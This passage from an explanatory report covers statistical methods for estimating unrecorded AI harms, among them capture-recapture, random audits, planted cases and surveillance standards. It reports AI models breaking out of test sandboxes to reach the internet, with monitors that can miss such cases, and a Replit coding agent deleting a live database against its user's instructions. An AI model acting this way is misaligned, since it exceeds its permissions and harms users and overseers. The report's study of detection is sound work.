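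Researchers can at least test a less complete list of events against a fuller one. California requires companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the AI Incident Database. The two sources showed almost no agreement on when risk was high or low (kappa was 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Analysts therefore couldn't correct the database's news-based counts by multiplying them all by the same number.

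### Four lists of deaths at sea

With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some links between them. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) estimated how many migrant deaths at sea went unrecorded. They used a database kept by the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency. It covers 1,562 deadly incidents from February 2014 to December 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing.

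Each record names its sources. Zens and Sigman sorted these into four lists: international organisations, governments, aid groups and the media. They also tried a version with the international organisations and aid groups merged. Applying the two-list formula to each pair of lists in that version gives three very different totals:

| Pair of lists | Incidents on each | On both | Estimated total |
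|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and media | 179 and 474 | 68 | 1,248 |
| International and aid groups, governments | 1,258 and 179 | 111 | 2,029 |
| International and aid groups, media | 1,258 and 474 | 205 | 2,909 |

The first total is impossibly low, because the database already has 1,562 incidents. Reporters often work from government press releases, so the same incidents appear in both government and media sources far more often than they would by chance.

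Zens and Sigman's model accounts for links between lists by assuming that incidents belong to hidden groups, called latent classes. Within each group, the lists are independent, but the groups differ in how likely each list is to include an incident.

An invented example with two lists shows why grouping matters. Suppose 500 large wrecks have a 60 percent chance of being on each list, and 500 small ones have a 10 percent chance. Each list will then have about 350 wrecks (300 large and 50 small), and the lists will share about 185 (180 large and 5 small). The formula estimates a total of 662 wrecks, although there were 1,000. Applied to each group separately, it gives the correct totals of 500 large and 500 small.

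In the real data nobody knows which group an incident belongs to. But four lists produce 15 visible patterns, such as "media only" or "governments and aid groups", and the model searches for groups that would explain how often each pattern occurs. It then works out how many incidents had the one pattern that nobody can see, absence from all four lists. If p1 to p4 are the chances that each list includes an incident from a certain group, the chance that all four miss it is

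(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4)

If each of the four lists has a 60 percent chance of recording an incident, all four miss about 3 percent of incidents, compared with 66 percent if each chance is 10 percent. The groups also differ in how many people typically die per incident, so the model can estimate missing deaths as well as missing incidents. The model allows the mix of groups to change every half-year because both the boats and the reporting changed over time.

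Zens and Sigman estimated between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents and between 31,922 and 41,413 deaths. If so, the database contains 53 to 72 percent of the incidents and 62 to 81 percent of the deaths. Its share of the deaths is higher because larger disasters are more likely to be reported. In their model, the chance of being reported is a little over 60 percent for incidents with few deaths and about 75 percent for larger ones.

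The researchers repeated the analysis with different groupings of sources and periods, and with 243 sets of starting assumptions, and most results were similar. They also tested their model on simulated data in which some incidents were much easier to detect than others. It underestimated the missing incidents by about 1 percent on average, compared with 60 percent for a simpler model that treated the lists as independent. The test favoured their model because the simulated incidents came in hidden groups like those the model assumes.

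Links that remain between lists within a group would make the estimate too low. The database's staff may also not have noted every source that reported an incident, and in the two-list formula such omissions raise the estimate. If staff noted only one source for half of the 120 incidents shared by the lists of 400 and 300, leaving out each list equally often, the lists would shrink to 370 and 270 and the overlap to 60. The estimate would then rise from 1,000 to 1,665. Zens and Sigman's total could therefore be too high, although they argue that missing sources would probably make their estimate of missed incidents too low.

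The model also has to extrapolate from incidents that left some trace, because there is no direct evidence about boats that sink with no survivors, no wreckage and nobody ashore who knows they sailed. Many AI harms also leave no trace, and they are harder to define than a death at sea.

### Checking a random sample

Reviewers can find harm that isn't on any list by checking a random sample of records, as in the hospital studies, provided the harm left evidence there. If they find none, the rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

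Let p be the true share of harmful cases. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3 / n

If reviewers read n randomly chosen cases and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the harmful cases they read, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s).

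Suppose a company reviews 10,000 random conversations and finds no harm, but its reviewers would recognise only half of the harmful ones (both numbers are invented). The upper bound is 3 / 5,000, or 0.06 percent, so a chatbot with a billion conversations could have had as many as 600,000 harmful ones. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million was harmful, the same reviewers would have to read 6 million without finding any harm.

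The calculation fails if the sample isn't random, for example because users delete their most embarrassing conversations. It also depends heavily on s, which companies rarely know. For harm that doesn't show in a transcript, such as what a user did after closing the app, s is zero, so a larger sample doesn't help.

A company that already has a list of suspected cases can combine it with a random sample. This solves the independence problem, because a random draw is no more likely to pick a case that is already on the list. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, developed the method for a cancer registry in Georgia that wanted to know how many patients' cancers had returned. The registry had reports of possible recurrences, some of them wrong. The team drew 200 breast cancer patients at random and had specialists check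 their medical records. Their formula is

total = (positive predictive value × cases on the list) + (new cases in the sample / share sampled)

Suppose software flags 2,000 of a chatbot's million conversations as harmful, and experts read a random sample of 10,000, or 1 percent (these numbers are also invented). The sample includes 20 flagged conversations, and the experts agree that 15 of them are harmful, so the positive predictive value is 75 percent. They also find eight harmful conversations that the software missed. The estimated total is 0.75 × 2,000 + 8 / 0.01 = 1,500 + 800 = 2,300, and the software's sensitivity is about 65 percent.

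Even in this fairly good case, the estimate of 800 is very uncertain. With only eight cases in the sample, the number of missed conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 1,600. The formula also assumes that the experts are always right. Medical records nearly justify that assumption for cancer, but experts often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful.

### Planting test events

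A company can measure its detection rate directly by hiding known cases among real ones. Suppose it plants 100 harmful conversations in its logs without telling the reviewers, who find 60 of them along with 30 real ones. If they find real cases at the same 60 percent rate, the logs contain 30 / 0.6 = 50 real ones. This is capture-recapture again, with the planted cases as the tagged fish. It gives a total of 100 × 90 / 60 = 150 harmful conversations, of which 100 were planted.

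Because only 100 cases were planted, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Finding 30 real cases would then put the total between about 43 and 60, and the range would be wider after allowing for chance in how many were found.

The bigger risk is that the planted cases are easier to find than real ones, because staff will tend to write conversations that look like harms they already know about. If reviewers find 60 percent of the planted cases but only 20 percent of the real ones, there are 150 real cases, three times the estimate. A detection rate measured with planted suicide conversations is also weak evidence of the rate for bad medical advice.

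Known real cases can serve the same purpose, but there are rarely enough of them. Anthropic's wide scan found all four break-ins that the company already knew about. A scan with a sensitivity of 47 percent would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47^4), so the result is good evidence only that the scan's sensitivity for such cases was about 47 percent or more. To support a claim of at least 90 percent, a company would have to find 29 out of 29 known cases, and for 95 percent, 59 out of 59. Known cases are also a biased sample, because cases that an earlier search found are probably easier to find again.

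### Asking the people at risk

Governments don't rely only on police records to measure crime. In the United States, the National Crime Victimization Survey asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. The estimate is simple:

total = population × share of a random sample who report the harm

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 randomly chosen adults have lost money in the past year to a scammer who used a cloned voice. In a country with 200 million adults, that suggests a million victims, and chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 740,000 to 1.3 million. If only five of the 50 told the police, about 10 percent of such cases reach police records. Separate questions could show how many victims noticed the fraud only later, or never told anyone. (These numbers are invented too.)

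Surveys of rare harms are very sensitive to wrong answers. If 20 of the 10,000 people wrongly report a scam, because it happened two years ago or the voice was a human impersonator's, the survey estimates a million victims when there are 600,000. Far more people could wrongly report a harm than could forget one, 9,950 compared with 50. NASA's pilot survey had similar problems with memory and unclear questions.

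A survey can't count people who don't know they were harmed, and it misses those who died. A rejected job applicant can say that an employer used AI, if the employer disclosed it, but not whether the software was biased.

### A sudden jump in scrutiny

Sometimes an outside event makes people search much harder in one place than in another, and the difference in what they find shows how much normally stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, when a scandal broke over its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, journalists and investors all had strong reasons to look for fraud.

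Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only fraud that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred it. They made two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud. It follows that

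share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The ratio was 0.34 for companies that had to correct their accounts for reasons other than clerical errors. The published totals imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) and 117 of the other companies (4.9 percent) had to make such corrections. The ratio was 0.29 for fraud that auditors exposed, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues combine the first two ratios to reach their best estimate, which is that only a third of fraud normally comes to light, with a range of 24 to 45 percent.

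They then used this ratio to estimate all securities fraud. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, and dividing that by 0.33 gives about 10 percent. They call this a minimum because some fraud surely escaped even the extra scrutiny. But the 0.33 ratio is for accounting problems, and they applied it to securities fraud of every kind. The ratio for securities fraud itself, 0.47, would give about 7 percent.

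Dyck and colleagues used eight measures of fraud and manipulation for 1998 to 2000 to check whether Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, and found no sign that they were. They also repeated the comparison for fraud detected from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This second check was weak for securities fraud because the ratio was 0.63 and there were only 53 cases.

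Suspicion can also produce more accusations against innocent companies. The securities cases were allegations, which the companies settled out of court. If former Andersen clients were more likely than other companies to be sued over the same conduct, the method would overstate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

A similar comparison of AI developers would be difficult. The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its records, but there are so few leading developers that ordinary differences between them could explain almost any result. Hospitals would be a better subject. If one state suddenly ordered its hospitals to review every late sepsis diagnosis, researchers could compare the software failures found there with those found in other states where hospitals use the same product.

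### Limits when little can be assumed

If no assumption about the missing cases seems safe, an analyst can still work out the lowest and highest totals that fit the data. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using them with AI incident databases, because the databases over-represent highly visible events.

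Suppose an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims. Doctors review 800 of the refusals and find that 40 were wrong, but the insurer has lost the records of the other 200. Anywhere from none to all of those 200 could have been wrong, so the total number of wrong refusals is between 40 and 240. If the doctors could review only 100 of the 1,000 refusals and found four wrong, the range would be 4 to 904. The range is always as wide as the number of missing cases, so although this method doesn't overstate what is known, it is often useless for harms that mostly go unrecorded.

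A modest assumption can narrow the range a great deal. If the 200 lost refusals were at most twice as likely to be wrong as the others, at most 20 of them were wrong, and the total number of wrong refusals is between 40 and 60. Readers who doubt the assumption can replace it with their own.

The upper bound depends on knowing that there were 1,000 refusals, and for most AI harms nobody knows the equivalent number. Tech Policy Press's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* notes that deepfakes have no registry of use and no agreed unit of exposure. Without such a number, nobody can calculate an upper bound from an incident database.

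Bounds can also help analysts judge trends. If recorded incidents triple from one year to the next, actual harm can have fallen only if the chance of an incident being recorded more than tripled. An analyst may be able to rule that out without knowing the chance in either year.

### Which method suits which harm

The best method depends mostly on who holds evidence of the harm.

| AI harm | Most promising method | Main difficulty |
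|---|---|---|
| Injuries in self-driving car crashes | Capture-recapture with police, hospital and insurance records | Matching records of the same crash |
| Dangerous advice from chatbots | Random audit, with planted cases to measure the reviewers' sensitivity | Deleted chats, and not knowing what users did next |
| Break-ins by AI agents during tests | Search of every transcript, with planted break-ins | Real break-ins may not resemble the planted ones |
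| Scams that use cloned voices | Survey of the public | Victims may not know that AI was involved |
| Wrong decisions on benefits or insurance | Random audit, with bounds for lost records | Outsiders need access to the files |
| Missed diagnoses | Comparison after a jump in scrutiny, or record review | Showing that the software contributed |
| Dependency on chatbots | Repeated surveys of the same users | Separating the chatbot's effect from earlier loneliness |

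To check hiring software for the kind of bias that the hospital software had, auditors would need a large random sample of applications, the applicants' group membership, and a measure of merit that didn't come from the hiring software.

None of these methods would work well for covert persuasion with an open-weight model. The developer has no logs to audit, the people persuaded have nothing to report in a survey, and incident lists contain only campaigns that somebody exposed. Researchers could plant AI-written posts to test how well a platform detects them, but the result would apply only to campaigns that resemble the test. Investigators might seize a propagandist's computer and count the messages on it, but that would give a total for one campaign without showing how many others there were.

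## How good are today's systems for detecting AI harm?

Health departments have long worked with records they know are incomplete. Many people with food poisoning never see a doctor, and doctors don't report every case they treat, but officials must decide whether the reports are good enough to act on. In 2001 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued guidelines for deciding this. They concern diseases, but most apply equally well to AI incidents.

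The reporting of fatal airline crashes does well on almost all of these standards. No source of AI incident data does nearly as well, and nobody has measured what share of real harms any of them includes.

### The CDC's standards

German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, describe nine attributes of a surveillance system. Simplicity and flexibility matter less for AI harm than the other seven:

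- **Sensitivity:** the share of true events that the system finds.
- **Positive predictive value:** the share of reported events that are true events.
- **Representativeness:** whether the recorded events resemble the real ones in when and where they happen and whom they affect.
- **Data quality:** whether the records are complete and correct. An easy measure is the share of answers that are blank or "unknown".
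- **Timeliness:** how quickly information moves from one step to the next.
- **Acceptability:** how willing people and organisations are to take part.
- **Stability:** whether the system works reliably and is available when needed.

Improving one attribute can make another worse, so German and colleagues advise evaluators to give most weight to the ones that matter for the system's purpose.

The guidelines are old, but CDC's archive still labels them "Current". In 2004 the agency added a supplement, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues. The guidelines also drew on a general framework for evaluating health programmes, which CDC (2024) has since updated.

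Some researchers use "completeness" to describe how many of a record's fields are filled in, and others use it to describe how many of the cases are recorded. *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues, 2014) calls the first internal completeness and the second external completeness, which it treats as the sensitivity of reporting. The study of cyclists' crashes used "complete" in the second sense. A database could list every known incident and still have low internal completeness because half its fields were blank.

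External completeness also leaves out cases that nobody diagnosed. If 1,000 people catch an infection, and doctors diagnose 200 of them and report 180, external completeness is 90 percent, but the records contain only 18 percent of the infections.

### Computing sensitivity and predictive value

Sensitivity and positive predictive value come from the same two-by-two table. This one describes an invented list of 100 AI incidents.

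| | Harm happened | No harm happened |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | A = 80 | B = 20 |
| Not on the list | C = 320 | D |

sensitivity = A / (A + C) = 80 / 400 = 20 percent

positive predictive value = A / (A + B) = 80 / 100 = 80 percent

An editor could calculate the positive predictive value by investigating all 100 entries. Sensitivity also requires C, the number of harms missing from the list, which the editor can't learn from the entries. Sensitivity would be 80 percent if C were 20 and 1 percent if C were 7,920, but the list would be the same in both cases. German and colleagues therefore write that measuring sensitivity usually requires data from outside the system, such as medical records or a separate registry.

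A detection system that misses many cases can still show a trend accurately if the share it detects stays about the same. That share can change when people become more aware of a problem, when new tests appear or when the method of surveillance changes. All three have happened with AI harm since 2024. The chatbot suicide lawsuits raised awareness, developers' transcript searches provided a new test, and new US rules changed how crashes are reported.

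### A scan that flagged 2.3 million transcripts per break-in

Raising sensitivity often means accepting more false alarms. An extreme example is the scan in which Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts because they showed signs of internet access, and the second stage found four incidents among them. The first stage's positive predictive value for such incidents was therefore

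4 / 9,200,000 = about 1 in 2.3 million

The result depends on what counts as one event. The four incidents happened in seven runs, so if each run produced one transcript, about 1 in 1.3 million flagged transcripts contained a break-in. Counting less serious harms would raise the share further. The first stage was actually looking for internet access, and it presumably did far better at detecting that.

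A very low predictive value was hard to avoid. If there were only four incidents, there was one in every 120 million transcripts, and the first stage improved those odds only about 52 times. Buehler and colleagues similarly argue that the predictive value of systems meant to detect bioterrorism will stay near zero while attacks remain extremely rare.

The cost of the second stage determines whether so many false alarms are tolerable. Checking 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take people about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 85 full-time staff. One minute is optimistic, since the runs with break-ins each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic used Claude instead of people. If a model could review a transcript for five cents (an invented price), the second stage would cost $460,000, or $115,000 per incident. Reviewing all 481 million transcripts at that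 price would cost about $24 million.

The second stage can raise false alarms too. If the model wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have to check about 9,200 transcripts, and about 1 in 2,300 of those would reveal a new incident. A small team could manage that, but a second stage that is cheap to run may also miss real cases. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a case in which a model wrote that the internet was a simulation.

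The value of a search also depends on what people can do with the results. German and colleagues describe a 1983 programme in Kentucky in which officials asked for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. The programme cost about $4,300 and found nine more cases than ordinary reporting would have. Officials then treated those patients' contacts, which prevented an estimated seven infections. Similarly, a developer that finds a break-in can warn a victim who may not have noticed it.

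### Blank fields and unknown delays

Researchers have found large gaps in AI incident records. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found that only six of their fields were compatible. The AI Incident Database had no fields for the affected industry or country, while AIAAIC had less detail on the people harmed. The data were generally not enough to judge how severe an incident was.

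Incident records often lack even a start date. Allmendinger and colleagues compared each harm with what the company had told investors beforehand, so they needed to know when the harm began. For 865 of their 1,901 incidents (46 percent), they found no reported start date and used the database's listed date instead. Their main results held with either kind of date, but missing start dates would be a bigger problem for a study of delays.

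*The Agent Incident Registry* collected 602 reports of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities and merged the duplicates into 487 records. It left several fields out of its analysis because too few sources covered them, including how much access an agent's tools had, how much money was at stake and whether safeguards worked. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would particularly want to know about the access and the safeguards.

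The registry does mark missing facts as unknown. If it required an answer to every question, some answers would be guesses, and the records might look more complete than they are. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and label each report as initial, follow-up or final. An evaluator could then see how many unknowns remained after the investigation.

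Delays should be fairly easy to measure for news-based databases. Richards and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database records the dates of the incident, each news story and the submission. No published study appears to have used these dates to measure the typical delay. Individual delays can be long. For example, the Kansas police officer's 2022 arrest entered the database in 2026.

The source of the delay also matters. Buehler and colleagues divide the delay into steps, starting when people are exposed to a disease and ending when officials intervene. In the earliest known break-in by one of Anthropic's models, almost all of the delay came between collecting the data and examining them. The company had a transcript of the run from January but found the incident only in August.

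### How four sources compare

The table applies the seven attributes to fatal airline crashes and to three sources of AI data. The mandatory reports include those on frontier models, cars and medical devices.

| Attribute | Fatal airline accident reporting | News-based AI databases | Mandatory AI reports | Developers' log searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Exact figure unknown, but almost certainly near 100% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; one scan found all four known break-ins again |
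| Positive predictive value | Exact figure unknown, but almost certainly near 100% | Unknown overall; 77 entries on one topic contained 3 distinct cases | Unknown | About 1 in 2.3 million for the first stage of one scan; otherwise unknown |
| Representativeness | High | Low; dramatic and English-language cases dominate | Low; the rules cover few sectors and mostly serious harms | Unknown; limited to transcripts that one developer kept |
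| Completeness of records | High for the aircraft and deaths, lower for causes | Low; 46% of one sample had no start date | Mixed; a third of AI device reports in one study were too vague to show whether AI was involved | High for what the model did, low for what happened next |
| Timeliness | Hours for the crash, often more than a year for the cause | Typical delay unknown; sometimes years | Often days after the company finds out; the time before that is unknown | Up to seven months in known cases |
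| Acceptability | High | Mixed; volunteers contribute, but companies seldom do | Unknown for frontier models; some carmakers redact heavily | Unknown; few developers have published a search |
| Stability | High; the NTSB has investigated since 1967 | Mixed; the OECD's total once fell by nearly 600 within days | Low so far; the US and EU have both recently changed their rules | Unknown |

The aviation column looks so good partly because it covers only fatal airline crashes. Most gear-up landings never reach the NTSB's database, so a column for them would look much more like the ones for AI.

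Mengesha and colleagues reduced the OECD monitor's 77 entries matching chatbots and self-harm for 2025 to three distinct cases. The other 74 were not necessarily false, since many repeated coverage of real events or described a wider pattern. But counting each entry as a separate case would have inflated the total by a factor of about 26.

*The Agent Incident Registry* offers a rare measure of how much the choice of sources affects the share of recorded incidents that involve harm. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 81 (24 percent) involved harm to a real party. The rest were mostly vulnerabilities and demonstrations by researchers. Leaving out the largest source, a website, raised the share to 31 percent, and leaving out the ten largest raised it to 40 percent. These percentages mainly reflect how many of the records came from security researchers and how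 many from people whose agents had gone wrong, not the chance that an agent will cause harm.

### When does zero mean zero?

If California received no reports of critical safety incidents for a year, there might have been none, or developers might not have looked for them. CDC's *Chapter 18*, on disease surveillance indicators, describes how health officials in Latin America dealt with the same problem while trying to eliminate polio.

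Polio can cause sudden paralysis, but so can other conditions, which occur at a steady rate. Officials therefore counted every child under 15 with sudden paralysis and tested for polio. They expected at least 1 case of paralysis per 100,000 children a year, so a country with 5 million children should have found at least 50. If it found 50 and none had polio, officials could be fairly confident that the disease was absent. If it found only 10, doctors were probably missing paralysed children, some of whom might have had polio.

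AI developers have no benchmark as good as the paralysis rate. One weak substitute is OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, another company with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 users with such signs. If it detected only 1,000, its detection would deserve a closer look. But the true rate may differ between products, and OpenAI's estimate is uncertain. Benchmarks are also scarce in public health, where even measles has none comparable to the paralysis rate, according to the CDC.

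Even without a benchmark, officials can check how hard people are looking by counting the suspected cases that doctors investigated and ruled out, or the laboratory tests that doctors requested. A developer could similarly publish how many transcripts it searched, how many looked suspicious and how many it cleared.

Merely requiring organizations to report that they have no cases is less useful. During the polio campaign, clinics had to send a weekly report even if they had no cases of paralysis. An evaluation in one country suggested that local staff were reporting zero without searching for cases. AI developers could do the same if a law only required them to certify that they knew of no incidents.

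Buehler and colleagues argue that a negative result is reassuring only if the system has been shown to detect events of the kind and size in question. Anthropic's scan partly meets that standard for break-ins, but not for harms such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Early warning, rates and causes

A source that is useless for other purposes may still be good for early warning, which depends on speed and on noticing new kinds of harm, and can tolerate many false alarms. In a study that German and colleagues cite, the typical case of shigellosis, a contagious gut infection, reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. For AI, users' posts and news stories can provide good early warning because a single convincing screenshot may reveal a new problem within hours. Log searches could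 be as fast if developers ran them continuously, but the best-documented searches covered months of past logs.

Measuring the rate of harm requires a count of incidents, the share of all incidents that the count catches, and a measure of how much the system is used. It may not matter if the data arrive a year late. Robotaxi companies that publish their mileage come closest to meeting these requirements. For chatbots, a random audit of conversations would be much better than even a long list of news stories.

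A few detailed records can be more useful than thousands of brief ones for learning about causes. Developers often have activity logs, which Ezell and colleagues noted are missing from public databases. Developers' searches may therefore be the best source for learning about causes, even when nobody knows how many incidents they missed.

Less detailed records can still help. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 92 such failures that no attacker caused. The paper compares its registry with InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and finds that every InjecAgent test starts with an attacker. A developer that used only those tests would not check for failures like the one at Replit. The registry helps reveal this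 gap in testing, even though it can't show how often such failures happen.
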